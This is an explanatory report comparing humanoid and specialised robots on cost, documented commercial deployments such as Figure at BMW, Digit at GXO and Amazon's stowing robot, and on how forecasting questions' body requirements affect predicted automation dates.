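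The robot's lifespan also matters because the example spreads its price over five years. Hindustan Times reports that Reflex, a Brooklyn firm that makes a wheeled humanoid, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. If a busy joint bends once every five seconds for 6,000 hours a year, its wires would reach that number after about four and a half years. A general robot with many joints has more places where wires can wear out, and when it breaks down, all its tasks stop at once, whereas a factory with separate machines would lose only one of them.

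### Integration often costs more than the robot

Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine. According to Jacobs, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, the other $80 pays for safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. Kelkar's estimate doesn't separate humanoids from other robots.

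If that split applied to the $50,000 specialised machine, integration would cost $200,000 instead of $50,000. The effect on the break-even point depends on how much of this cost the general robot avoids repeating. If the factory pays $200,000 once for the general robot and then $25,000 for each task, break-even falls from 3 tasks to 1.8. If every task needs another $200,000, the general robot saves nothing on integration and break-even rises to 3.3 tasks.

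Some costs, such as safety fencing, may repeat at each station where a general robot works. A specialised machine needs one fence, but a general robot that works at four stations may need four, or a fenced route between them. The savings would be much larger if the robot could work safely without a fence, so the unfinished safety standard for balancing robots also matters for cost.

Jacobs suggests that humanoids could avoid some of the safety costs because they are much lighter than industrial machines. Tesla's Optimus weighs about 57 kg and Unitree's G1 about 35 kg. Low weight reduces the harm from a collision, but a light wheeled robot would have the same benefit without the danger of falls.

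Software could also reduce integration costs. If a worker could show a general robot a new task in an afternoon, the $25,000 integration cost per task might almost disappear, which would lower the break-even point from 3 tasks to 2.4. The same software would also make specialised machines easier to set up, so the general robot would keep only part of that advantage.

### Falling prices

Humanoid prices have fallen fast. The average humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, cost 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. By 2025 the average had fallen 72%, to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000 at the same exchange rate). The average can also fall because customers switch to smaller models, so the price of any one model may have fallen by less.

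The same 72% cut would lower the price of the general robot in the example from $100,000 to $28,000, but it would move the break-even point only from 3 tasks to 2.3. Supervision, upkeep and integration would still cost as much as before. Forecasters who assume that robots will spread as fast as their prices fall leave out these costs, which make up most of the total.

Machines a factory already owns are even harder to displace. The factory has already paid for them and their integration, so a new robot saves money only if its full cost is lower than their running costs. In the example, four installed specialised machines cost $20,000 a year to run, while a general robot doing the same four tasks would cost $60,000 a year even if the maker gave it away. General robots should therefore spread first to new sites and to work that people still do by hand, and replace specialised machines mainly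 when they wear out.

Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, gives a higher price range for humanoids, $50,000 to $250,000, and says that most makers of purpose-built robots promise that their machines will pay for themselves in about five years. He runs Exotec, which sells specialised warehouse robots. If general robots are improving quickly, some buyers may put off a purchase because five years is a long time to wait for the money back. But a firm that waits has to keep paying people to do the work.

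### Does one design get cheaper faster than ten?

Supporters of a single general body can argue that it would benefit more from mass production. Manufacturers often find that every doubling of total output cuts the cost of a unit by a roughly constant percentage. If that percentage is L, expressed as a fraction, then

new cost = old cost × (1 − L)^d

where d is the number of doublings. Suppose L is 0.2, and the industry can make either 100,000 robots of one general design or 10,000 of each of ten specialised designs. The general design has ten times the output, which is about 3.3 doublings, so its cost falls by a further 52%. A specialised robot with the same parts would then cost 2.1 times as much.

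Robots of different shapes share many components, which weakens this argument. They use similar motors, gearboxes, batteries, cameras and computer chips, and a motor factory benefits from every order, whatever robot the motors go into. If shared parts make up 70% of the cost, the smaller output raises only the other 30%, and the specialised robot costs 1.33 times as much instead of 2.1. A specialised robot also usually needs fewer parts. If it could do without a quarter of them by value, the extra cost would disappear.

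Other products already make robot parts cheaper and better. Reflex's chief executive told Hindustan Times that consumer drones created a market for smaller, stronger and more efficient motors, and electric vehicles led to similar progress in batteries, according to the article. Moulin agrees that humanoids benefit when specialised robots increase demand for motors and sensors. This suggests that growth in either kind of robot makes both cheaper.

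Sharing has limits, though. An investor in specialised robots concedes in The Business Times that a hundred sales in a small home market would never be enough to bring down the cost of parts. A rare machine also needs its own frame, spare parts and repair staff. Liu, Yue and colleagues add that a standard body lets companies share training data and controllers and build up evidence of safety. They argue for redesigning the body, and two of them are affiliated with a company, DexForce, so they had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of keeping a standard one.

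They also note that it may be cheaper to give a standard robot a new gripper or tool than to redesign its body. A factory may then not have to choose between one humanoid and ten specialised machines, because it could buy ten tools for the same pair of arms. The tools would recover some of the speed that a general body gives up, and the expensive parts would stay in use all day.

### Paying for legs

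The general robot doesn't need to look like a person to provide these savings. A wheeled robot with two arms could move between four tasks just as a humanoid could, provided the tasks were on the same floor. Legs cost more than wheels, so they are worth adding only if their own benefits cover the difference.

Suppose legs add $30,000 to the price of the general robot, or $6,000 a year. If the robot has time to spare and legs let it take over one upstairs task that would otherwise need a specialised machine, the factory saves $20,000 a year. A single staircase could therefore justify the legs. But a $100,000 lift that lasts 20 years would cost $5,000 a year before maintenance, and every wheeled robot in the building could use it. Legs make more sense in a building with only one robot, or where nobody can install a lift.

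Homes fit that description best, because they have many short tasks and often a staircase. Even Moulin thinks humanoids may make sense there, though he asks whether anyone would choose one over a $1,000 dishwasher to wash the dishes. The dishwasher is clearly better at washing, but it can't clear the table or load itself, so a household might want both. Supervision is the harder problem. A factory might pay $20,000 a year for someone to watch over a robot that does four jobs, but very few families could afford that, so a home robot would have to work almost entirely on its own.

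## What paid work have humanoid and specialised robots done?

The cost of a robot's work depends on how fast it works, how many hours it runs and how often a person has to help. Robots in paid use can provide real figures for all three, but companies usually publish totals instead, such as boxes moved, and leave out failures and human help.

In a 2026 review, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated autonomous robots on 14 tasks, judging whichever robot did each task best, regardless of its shape. Only two tasks, underwater inspection and handling varied warehouse goods, had reached full commercial use. Two more, delivering food and carrying people around large buildings, were in pilot use. The robots rated on those four tasks were arms, wheeled machines, four-legged robots, drones and submersibles, and none was a humanoid. Epoch AI classed the other ten tasks, from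 folding laundry to assembling furniture, as still at the laboratory stage.

Three of the four leading tasks consist mostly of moving around, which requires less precision than handling objects. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. The fairest comparison is therefore between robots whose paid work is handling objects.

### Figure's robots at BMW

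The best-documented humanoid job was at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional arms welded them. Over 11 months, they ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW Group gives the same number of cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots and calls the work a pilot project.

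Figure published three targets for the robot but not the results. The robot had to finish each cycle within 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and get through each shift without anyone having to pause or reset it.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts would take 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about 150 seconds per cycle, well above the 84-second target. The robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line, so the published totals don't show whether it kept pace.

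Figure estimates that the robots walked more than 200 miles, or about 11 metres per cycle. The job needed a robot that could move, but the trips were short and on a factory floor, so a two-armed robot on wheels might have managed them.

Figure's public claims greatly exaggerated the work its robots were doing. In February 2025 its chief executive wrote that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at a time, and that it practised a single task outside production hours until some point in March. It then began doing that task during live production.

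In 2026 Figure brought a newer model to the plant to pick parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the robot stepping and shifting its weight as it places parts and pulls a heavy cart. This uses the whole body far more than loading sheet metal did, and a second job at the same plant is some evidence of versatility. However, Figure calls it a "first demonstration" and gives no speed or success rate. Figure also argues that fixed automation could not do the work, but does not compare the robot with an arm on wheels.

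### Digit's 100,000 totes

Agility Robotics has a longer commercial record with Digit but has published less detail about it. Agility's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) covers the warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO handles orders for Spanx. Digit lifts totes from small mobile robots onto a conveyor and stacks totes on the floor. Agility presents this as proof of multi-tasking, though both jobs consist of moving totes from one place to another.

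The announcement came about 17 months after the commercial contract began in June 2024. If the robots worked five days a week, they moved an average of about 270 totes a day, or about one every two minutes over an eight-hour shift. The daily number probably rose as the robots improved. Agility did not say how many robots shared the work, how many hours they ran, how often they failed or how often people stepped in.

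GXO, which had used Digit for two years, agreed in October 2026 to use it at two more warehouses from early 2027. A repeat order is better evidence than a video. But Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) reports that the companies gave the total as more than 100,000 totes, the same figure as eleven months earlier, and did not disclose running costs or labour savings. KultureGeek's *Digit* suggests judging the new sites on availability, human interventions and the cost of each tote moved.

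Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its customers. That is roughly 50 times the running time at BMW, but it isn't clear how much was productive work. Accounts of Digit's deployment also differ. Crowe (2026) writes in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Agility said it had deployed Digit at nine customer sites. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* refers to "deployment commitments" at nine, and The Robot Report describes the robot as in commercial trials.

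Agility's accounts suggest that few of these robots brought in much revenue. The company had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025, more than half of it from one investor that bought five robots. Dynamo, an investment firm, calculates from the accounts that the year's subscription income equalled about 25 robot-months, or two robots rented out all year. Agility owned $15.9 million of equipment at the end of the year, mostly robots placed with customers, so customers probably had many more than two. The most likely explanation is that many were on trials that brought in little or no rent.

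Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler* reports that the current model, Digit 4, has mostly handled totes and has worked behind physical barriers. Digit 4 can work for two hours per hour of charging, which limits it to 16 hours of work a day.

### Amazon's stowing robot

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller record for a task-optimised robot, which packs goods into fabric shelves in an Amazon warehouse. People do this job more than 14 billion times a year. The shelves are crowded, and elastic bands across the front stop things falling out when a mobile robot moves them.

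A person usually does the job with two hands, moving the bands and the stored items with one and pushing the new item in with the other. Amazon's engineers divided it among several machines:

1. A person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor. One person feeds three robots.
2. Each robot has a rack that holds 32 waiting items. Software matches an item to a gap that it predicts the robot can make on a shelf.
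3. A small arm turns the item with a foam disc so that it will fit.
4. A separate machine pulls the elastic bands aside with a hook.
5. The main arm pushes the stored items over with a thin aluminium plank. It holds the new item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, which feed the item into the gap.

The main arm is mounted on a frame that moves it sideways and up and down, so it can reach every shelf. People doing the job by hand have to crouch for the low shelves and climb a step ladder for the high ones, so the human body is a poor fit for this workplace.

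In March 2025 the robots stored an average of 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stored 243. People are still faster at rearranging a crowded shelf, but the robots make up most of the difference by doing several steps at once. Three robots fed by one person store 672 items an hour, 2.8 times what that person would store by hand.

Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts:

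| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% |
| Robot kept hold of the item and could try again later | 9.31% |
| Something fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% |
| Damage | 0.24% |

The attempts in the second row waste only time. The robot deliberately tries some tight fits because sending one set of shelves away and waiting for another takes at least six seconds. The last three rows are defects, which leave people to deal with fallen or damaged goods. At these rates, three robots would produce about 38 defects an hour, which would offset part of the labour saved. Hudson and colleagues say that further expansion depends on reducing these defects.

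Epoch AI describes Vulcan, an Amazon warehouse robot, and cites roboticists who estimate that robots in such warehouses are more than 99% reliable. Amazon's own defect count suggests much lower reliability. The roboticists may have been thinking of simpler tasks, or may not have counted a dropped item as a failure if the robot kept working.

This design limits the robot to one task. It is built around one kind of shelf and cannot leave its station. This hardly matters to Amazon because the task is so large. A robot that stored 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day would store about 1.6 million a year, so Amazon would need nearly 7,000 of them to handle the 80% of items that the system is meant to cover.

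### Lorries, towels and wheeled arms

Stretch, a wheeled robot from Boston Dynamics with one large arm, unloads heavy boxes from lorries and shipping containers. Epoch AI reports that it works in warehouses for the clothing company Gap, apparently faster than people. An employee has to bring it to each container, and after that it works by itself. Boston Dynamics, which also makes the humanoid Atlas, chose a very different body for this job, which it wanted to automate soon.

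The largest fleets do even narrower jobs. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks that haul material around remote mines with little human oversight. Amazon has more than a million robots of all kinds, but most have limited autonomy. Ambi's machines have sorted 100 million parcels, about a thousand times the number of totes Digit had moved at GXO.

DYNA Robotics has some of the best figures for handling soft objects. According to Epoch AI, its robot folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run, with 99.4% success and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. In commercial use, DYNA's system then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. That is about 2,200 towels a day, so DYNA must have used several robots unless they folded towels much faster than napkins.

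The table compares four of these deployments. A dash means that the accounts above give no figure.

| | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at GXO | Amazon's stowing robot | DYNA's towel folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Load metal parts for welding | Move and stack totes | Pack goods onto shelves | Fold towels |
| Robots | 2 | – | – | – |
| Output | Over 90,000 parts | Over 100,000 totes | Over 500,000 items | Over 200,000 towels |
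| Running time | Over 1,250 hours | – | – | – |
| Speed against a person | – | – | 92% | About 60%, on napkins |
| Success rate | Only a target, above 99% | – | 86% | 99% |
| Human help | Only a target, none | – | Needed for most of the 5% that were defects | None in a 24-hour test |
| Who reported it | Figure, partly confirmed by BMW | Agility and GXO | Amazon | DYNA, through Epoch AI |

All four sets of figures come from companies with an interest in the result. Amazon's are the most trustworthy because its engineers published failures as well as successes.

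Robots with arms on a wheeled base fall between the humanoids and the single-task machines, and there are fewer figures on their paid work. Hindustan Times reported that Reflex's two-metre robot was answering the door and receiving deliveries at the company's own premises in Brooklyn. Loki Robotics makes a one-armed wheeled cleaning robot, and Epoch AI reports that it has worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. It can use a lift and take out the rubbish, but it can't tie the bag and is roughly ten times slower than a person. Remote operators also had to take over in many unusual situations.

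Some paid jobs are partly a way to collect training data. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean homes in San Francisco with a humanoid, and the company uses what the robot records there for training. Counterpoint, a research firm cited in a Hindustan Times article about humanoids, estimates that buyers wanted more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 for shows, research or data collection. Sales can therefore rise quickly while robots do very little of the work that people are paid for.

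### How demonstrations mislead

A short video shows that a robot did something at least once. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of n successes in a row = pⁿ

Physical Intelligence reported that its robots succeeded in an average of 52% of attempts at Holson's household tasks. Most companies release only a clip of a success. With a 52% success rate, a company that filmed five attempts would have a 97% chance of recording at least one success, but the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 1 in 700.

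A high success rate per cycle is not enough for long shifts. Figure's robots averaged about 240 cycles in each ten-hour shift at BMW. If they had placed the parts correctly in exactly 99% of cycles, a typical shift would still have had two or three bad cycles, and only about 9% of shifts would have had none. To avoid needing help, the robots would have had to notice and correct most of those errors themselves.

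Editing a video can hide how slow a robot is, as well as its failures. Epoch AI notes that companies often speed up their footage, by as much as ten times for robots tidying a bedroom. Figure's video of a humanoid sorting parcels is unusually informative because it runs for an hour without a cut. The robot handled about 95% of parcels correctly but was roughly four times slower than an average worker.

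Viewers usually can't tell whether software or a hidden teleoperator is controlling a robot. Epoch AI judged that 1X's home robot Neo did not appear to be working autonomously in one video of it watering plants. A business can reasonably rely on remote help, as Loki does with its cleaning robots, but that help changes the cost of the work and what the work shows the robot can do.

The setting of a demonstration may be arranged to suit the robot. At the University of California, Berkeley, a robot positioned planks for a simple IKEA shelf, but a person did all the screwing and one plank had specially made handles. Tesla showed Optimus dropping a rubbish bag into a bin inside a controlled training warehouse. Neither video shows how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar home. Epoch AI considers working in unfamiliar homes the main obstacle to wider use.

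Acrobatics are an especially misleading guide to whether a robot can do useful work. A backflip shows that the motors and balance software are very good, but it is almost no evidence that the robot could pack a box. Jim Fan of NVIDIA compares many humanoids to a blind gymnast. They learn a routine in simulation and then perform it without reacting to their surroundings, so an unexpected kerb or a small child can make them fall.

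Short tests can overstate a robot's performance, even when they are run honestly. When Hudson and colleagues compared two versions of their planning software at one station, the standard version stored about 308 items an hour. Over a month, the robots using it averaged 224 an hour. The shelves may have been emptier in the test, but ordinary operation also includes jams, repairs and runs of awkward goods. Wear takes even longer to appear. At BMW, the forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often, so Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

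### What follows for body shape

Specialised machines have done far more paid work than humanoids. Amazon's stowing robot has a very unhuman design, yet it can nearly match people at a fiddly job once thought to need two skilled hands. Epoch AI concludes that the humanoid shape is rarely the best for industrial work, but sees an advantage in homes, where a robot has to fit into spaces made for people.

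Specialised robots are ahead partly because companies have had decades to improve arms and wheeled carts, while humanoids with useful software are only a few years old. Jobs are also designed around specialised robots, whereas customers usually try humanoids on whatever work they are willing to risk disrupting.

The paid work done by Figure 02 and Digit has not tested the main arguments for a human shape. Figure 02 did one task and Digit has mostly moved totes, so neither has shown that one robot can do several jobs in a week. Neither robot's job is known to have involved stairs. Success at this work therefore gives little reason to think that legs are worth their cost.

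Customers' choices are some evidence in favour of humanoids. According to Agility Robotics, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company evaluated "a number of robots" before it signed a contract for Digit. But the announcement does not name the other robots, and a large firm may run a few humanoids mainly to learn about them. Amazon, another customer, is also an investor in Agility.

A better test would put a walking robot and a wheeled one with the same arms and software on the same job for several months, and count the output, stoppages and hours of human help. None of these companies has published such a test. The next real evidence may come from a single contract described in *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026), a Russian report on Agility Robotics' stock-market listing. The contract is for more than 1,000 Digit 5 robots, a new model that Agility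 designed to work without barriers. Deliveries should start in the first half of 2027, and the customer will pay over three years if the robots arrive on time and perform as promised.

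## What kind of body do forecasting questions assume?

If Agility delivers its 1,000 Digit 5 robots and they perform as promised, only some forecasts about robots will come closer to being right. This is because forecasts differ in their resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when a forecast event has happened. Some criteria count any machine that does the job, while others require two legs, often because of a single word.

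### Questions that accept any body

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One question asked when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another asked when it would be possible to build such machines for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Neither question specifies the machines' shape, so a mix of driverless lorries, welding arms and wheeled cleaners could satisfy either one. The 69-year gap therefore can't come from different assumptions about the body. The two events are nearly the same, and the wording probably caused most of the gap.

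The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, assumed no body in its survey of April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so AGI could arrive while people still did all the plumbing. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047.

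Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a much-cited question about the "first general AI system" whose rules do include a robot. A copy on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, repeats the rules under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The system must pass a two-hour conversation test with sceptical judges, an exam covering many subjects and a programming test. It must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, by following written instructions.

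The phrase "when equipped with appropriate actuators" seems to allow whatever arms and grippers suit the job, including a pair of arms bolted to a bench, since actuators are the motors and other devices that move a robot. The rules do require the software to be unified. The same system must build the car and answer the exam questions, and it should be able to report its progress and name the parts as it works.

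This question is a weak test of physical work. One successful demonstration is enough, so a system that usually failed could pass. The question can also resolve without a public demonstration, if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. Readers shouldn't treat a forecast date for this event as the date when robots will be working in kitchens or on building sites.

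In late October 2026, the median forecast for the Metaculus question that includes a robot test was November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. A year earlier the median was June 2033, as displayed beside a question that Anthony (2020) posted on the site. The site's question about a "weakly general" system, which has no robot test, had a median of September 2027. The two questions also set different written tests, so the three-year gap can't be attributed to the robot test alone.

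The question that requires a robot has a median about twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which requires none. The institute's question sets a far higher threshold for mental work, since it covers every non-physical occupation instead of three tests, and different people answered it. The assumed body is only one of the things that can move a forecast, and here it clearly isn't the largest.

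### The Epoch AI robotics questions

Metaculus and Epoch AI released ten robotics questions in April 2026. The questions accompany *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which treats humanoids, four-legged robots, arms, wheeled robots and drones separately and allows that the future may belong to coordinated fleets of different kinds of robots. The question titles, listed in Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, reflect the same approach, and none of the questions requires a humanoid.

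Two forecasting questions are about when "commercially available robots" will be able to build IKEA furniture and a personal computer on their own. The word "commercially" excludes laboratory prototypes, but the titles don't limit the robots' shape. A third question is about "general-purpose robots" that can build a small house. That phrase allows any shape but excludes machines made only for housebuilding, so the question might stay open even if a driverless crane, a digger and a bricklaying arm built a house with no human help.

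Three more questions specify a non-humanoid machine: delivery drones, military quadrupeds (four-legged robots) and unmanned ground vehicles, which run on wheels or tracks. The other four are about company valuations, components, a possible $500 billion manufacturing project and the spread of household robots.

The two military questions show how much one word can change a forecast. In October 2026 forecasters gave a 40% chance that some country's armed forces would deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in a war zone before 2031. The other question's page includes an estimate that Ukraine alone used 15,000 unmanned ground vehicles in 2025. If that is right, a question about 5,000 ground robots of any shape would already have resolved as yes.

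### Questions that insist on a humanoid

The AI Impacts survey also asks when a machine will beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets "using a bipedal robot body". Without the specified body, the question would be pointless because a car can already win.

Manifold's *Will we see autonomous humanoid farmer robots by the end of 2025?* required a humanoid that could plant rice by itself for a full day, as a farm worker does. It excluded any "specialized machine with a different form factor like autonomous tractors". The market resolved no, which is correct under the rules but is almost no evidence of how much farm work machines were doing by then.

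The body matters less obviously in a Manifold question about Lego, which requires a humanoid to unbox a newly released set of at least 5,000 pieces, read the manual and build the model without help. The task is much like assembling the Ferrari in the Metaculus question, and legs don't help with clicking bricks together. But two excellent arms on a bench could pass the Ferrari test and would fail this one because they aren't a humanoid.

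Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* excludes toys and counts any other robot that stands between 1.25 and 3 metres tall, weighs between 25 and 500 kg, and can lift a 5 kg box off the floor and walk 10 metres with it. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is well within these limits. The rule is easy to check, though people could still disagree about whether a robot on wheels can "walk". One trader on the page raised a different concern, that the humanoid might not be the shape that catches on.

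Some questions are even narrower. One Metaculus question is about when "Tesla Bots" will be available to American consumers, so a better robot from another company could never resolve it. Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges…* (2023) has the strictest requirement. The public must find the robot indistinguishable from a person, so skin and facial expression would matter as much as dexterity. At the other extreme, Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available, at a price…* (2022) concerns a manipulator that costs less than $1,000 and mentions no other part of a body.

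### Which dates can be compared

The table collects the median dates. "Date of figure" is when the site displayed the median or when the survey took place.

| Event | Body required | Median | Source | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | Any | 2047 | AI Impacts | Late 2023 |
| The same for every occupation | Any | 2116 | AI Impacts | Late 2023 |
| AGI in non-physical occupations | None | 2050 (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 |
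| First general AI system | Any suitable actuators | November 2030 | Metaculus | October 2026 |
| Robots build IKEA furniture | Any on the market | November 2029 | Metaculus | October 2026 |
| Robots build a personal computer | Any on the market | February 2030 | Metaculus | October 2026 |
| Robots build a small house | Any general-purpose robot | August 2032 | Metaculus | October 2026 |
| General-purpose manipulator under $1,000 | A manipulator | July 2032 | Metaculus | November 2025 |
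| Tesla Bots on sale to US consumers | Tesla's humanoid | May 2029 | Metaculus | October 2025 |
| Robot indistinguishable from a person | Complete human likeness | February 2050 | Metaculus | December 2024 |

The furniture, computer and house questions are the most comparable, since they belong to one series and their medians come from the same day. They involve different tasks but assume nearly the same body. Even these medians are rough, because only 16 to 32 people had answered each question, compared with about 1,900 for the question on the first general AI system.

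Most other pairs in the table are not comparable. Tesla could sell a robot that does very little, so forecasting when a product will go on sale is different from forecasting when a machine will be able to do something. The Forecasting Research Institute's date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which its median expert gave an 80% chance, while the Metaculus dates are not.

Old forecasts are a further problem because opinion has moved quickly. In June 2026, the median for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* was August 2030, six months later than it had been the previous October. Metaculus put the chance of a general-purpose robot that learns from video and costs under $20,000 before 2030 at about 45% in October 2025 and 74% by the following July. Uncertainty about the resolution criteria, which might let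 more robots qualify, is among the reasons that page lists for a higher chance.

Forecasts can also differ when the body and the task are the same. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 49% in December 2025, which puts the median around the start of 2030. Two months earlier, the Metaculus median for an almost identically worded question was August 2032. Questions can also differ in their deadlines in ways their titles don't show. The title of Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* suggests a cut-off at the end of 2029, but according to the text underneath, the answer depends on what robots can do in December 2030.

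No two questions here keep the task fixed and change only the body. A good pair would ask the same people when any robot on the market will build IKEA furniture and when a walking humanoid on the market will do it. The gap between the two median dates would measure how much the assumed body matters. Without such a pair, we can only guess the size of the gap, but the humanoid date should not be earlier, because a humanoid that builds the furniture also counts as a robot that builds it.

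### Why requiring one body can't bring the date forward

Let T(b, t) be the date when body b first does task t as well as a person. Three claims about full automation then have these dates:

every task is done by some robot: A = maxₜ minᵦ T(b, t)

one robot does every task: B = minᵦ maxₜ T(b, t)

a humanoid does every task: H = maxₜ T(humanoid, t)

To find A, take each task in turn, note when the first body of any kind can do it, and then wait for the last of those dates. To find B, note when each body masters its last task and pick the body that finishes first. The order is always

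A ≤ B ≤ H

On date B a single body can do every task, so every task has a robot that can do it, and A can't be later than B. On date H the humanoid can do every task. The humanoid is one of the bodies, so B can't be later than H.

The dates in this example are invented.

| Body | Unload a lorry | Clean a hotel room | Repair a boiler in a cellar | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot on wheels | 2029 | 2033 | Never | Never |
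| Four-legged robot with two arms | 2034 | 2040 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Walking humanoid | 2035 | 2042 | 2041 | 2042 |
| Whichever is first | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 | 2036 |

By 2036, each job can be done by at least one robot, so A is 2036. The wheeled robot does two of the jobs and the four-legged one does the boiler job. B is 2040, when the four-legged robot learns to clean a hotel room, and H is 2042. All three dates describe the same future with the same machines. At the end of 2034, a forecaster who counts any robot would report two of the three jobs as automated, and one who counts only humanoids would report none.

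The argument fixes the order of the dates but not the gaps between them, which could be zero. If the humanoid could repair the boiler in 2036 and had learned the other two jobs by then, A, B and H would all be 2036. Supporters of humanoids may expect a result like this because they think the last jobs robots master will be those in cellars and up ladders, where a human-like body helps most. So someone can accept the inequality and still think requiring a humanoid makes no practical difference.

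The same order applies to probabilities. Because A never comes after B in any possible future, a consistent forecaster must think A at least as likely as B to have happened by 2040, or by any other year, and must give A a median date no later than B's. If one group of people forecasts A and another forecasts B, their answers can easily break this order, because the second group may be more optimistic about everything.

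A question can also restrict the software. The Metaculus question about general AI lets the body vary but requires one unified system to pass all the tests. If several separate programs would have passed them sooner, that requirement makes the question resolve later, just as requiring one body does.

### Where the argument stops

The dates in the table depend on what people choose to build, although the table presents them as fixed. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* describes a forecast that investment in humanoids would tail off because few customers had a use for them. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, as investors bet that AI models would eventually make the robots useful. The extra money should make the humanoid's dates earlier, and may make the other robots' dates later if it would otherwise have funded them.

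Suppose investors put nearly all their money into humanoids and the humanoid masters all three jobs by 2034 instead of 2042. All three jobs would then have a robot two years sooner than in the original table. A is still no later than H in that future, but the inequality only compares two ways of counting within the same world. It can't rule out that investing mostly in one body would get robots into all three jobs sooner than dividing the money among several.

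A mixed fleet also has to pass work between machines, which is itself a task. A single robot can strip a bed and load the washing machine while keeping hold of the sheets, but if two robots split the job, one has to pass the sheets to the other or a third machine has to fetch them. If no machine could manage these handovers until 2041, a mixed fleet in the example would finish in 2041, a year after the four-legged robot that works alone. The two dates would then cover different lists of tasks, because the fleet has four to master and the single robot has three. Handovers could matter a lot in a home or hospital, but they hardly matter for work done in separate places, such as unloading lorries and repairing boilers.

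People could also disagree about what counts as one body. If a cart, an arm and a drone share software and a buyer leases them together, the set could count as a single robot, which would remove the difference between A and B.

Finally, "as well as a person" does not specify the cost, the speed or how often the robot may fail. After its own forecast failed, State of AI similarly recommends that a robotics forecast specify whether it concerns technical ability, repeat orders, profitability or investor interest. The failed forecast was about money, so State of AI's doubts about customers could still prove right.

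### Results or shape?

Driverless cars are the best argument for judging forecasting questions by results. A question that required a humanoid at the wheel would still be open today, even though driverless taxis carry paying passengers. That open question would be irrelevant to the passenger, the taxi driver and the city.

The 2026 Beijing half-marathon is the opposite case. In the 2025 race, the robots stumbled and broke down, and spectators treated them as a sideshow. A year later, several outpaced the human runners and some broke records, according to UnHerd. The improvement was remarkable only because the robots had legs, since machines have been able to cover about 21 km faster than a person for more than a century.

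UnHerd suggests that the durability humanoids showed in the race might soon suit them to industrial work. Finishing a half-marathon is some evidence for this, since it requires durable hip and knee motors. But running barely tests the hands, and the forearm was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often at BMW. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg accepts that robots can now run a half-marathon faster than a person but adds that humanoids still can't tie a shoe or chop vegetables.

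The race is more directly relevant to the AI Impacts question about 5 km. A robot that outruns good runners over 21 km is clearly close to meeting that milestone, though it would have to beat the world's fastest people, who run faster over 5 km than over 21 km. When a robot does win, it will have hardly any effect on paid work.

A forecast of how much work machines will do should count results, whatever body produces them, while a forecast about a particular body should specify that body. For example, someone who has invested in a humanoid maker needs to know whether humanoids will sell, but a builder whose site is full of ladders needs to know whether any machine can climb them. People make mistakes when they read an answer to one kind of question as an answer to the other.

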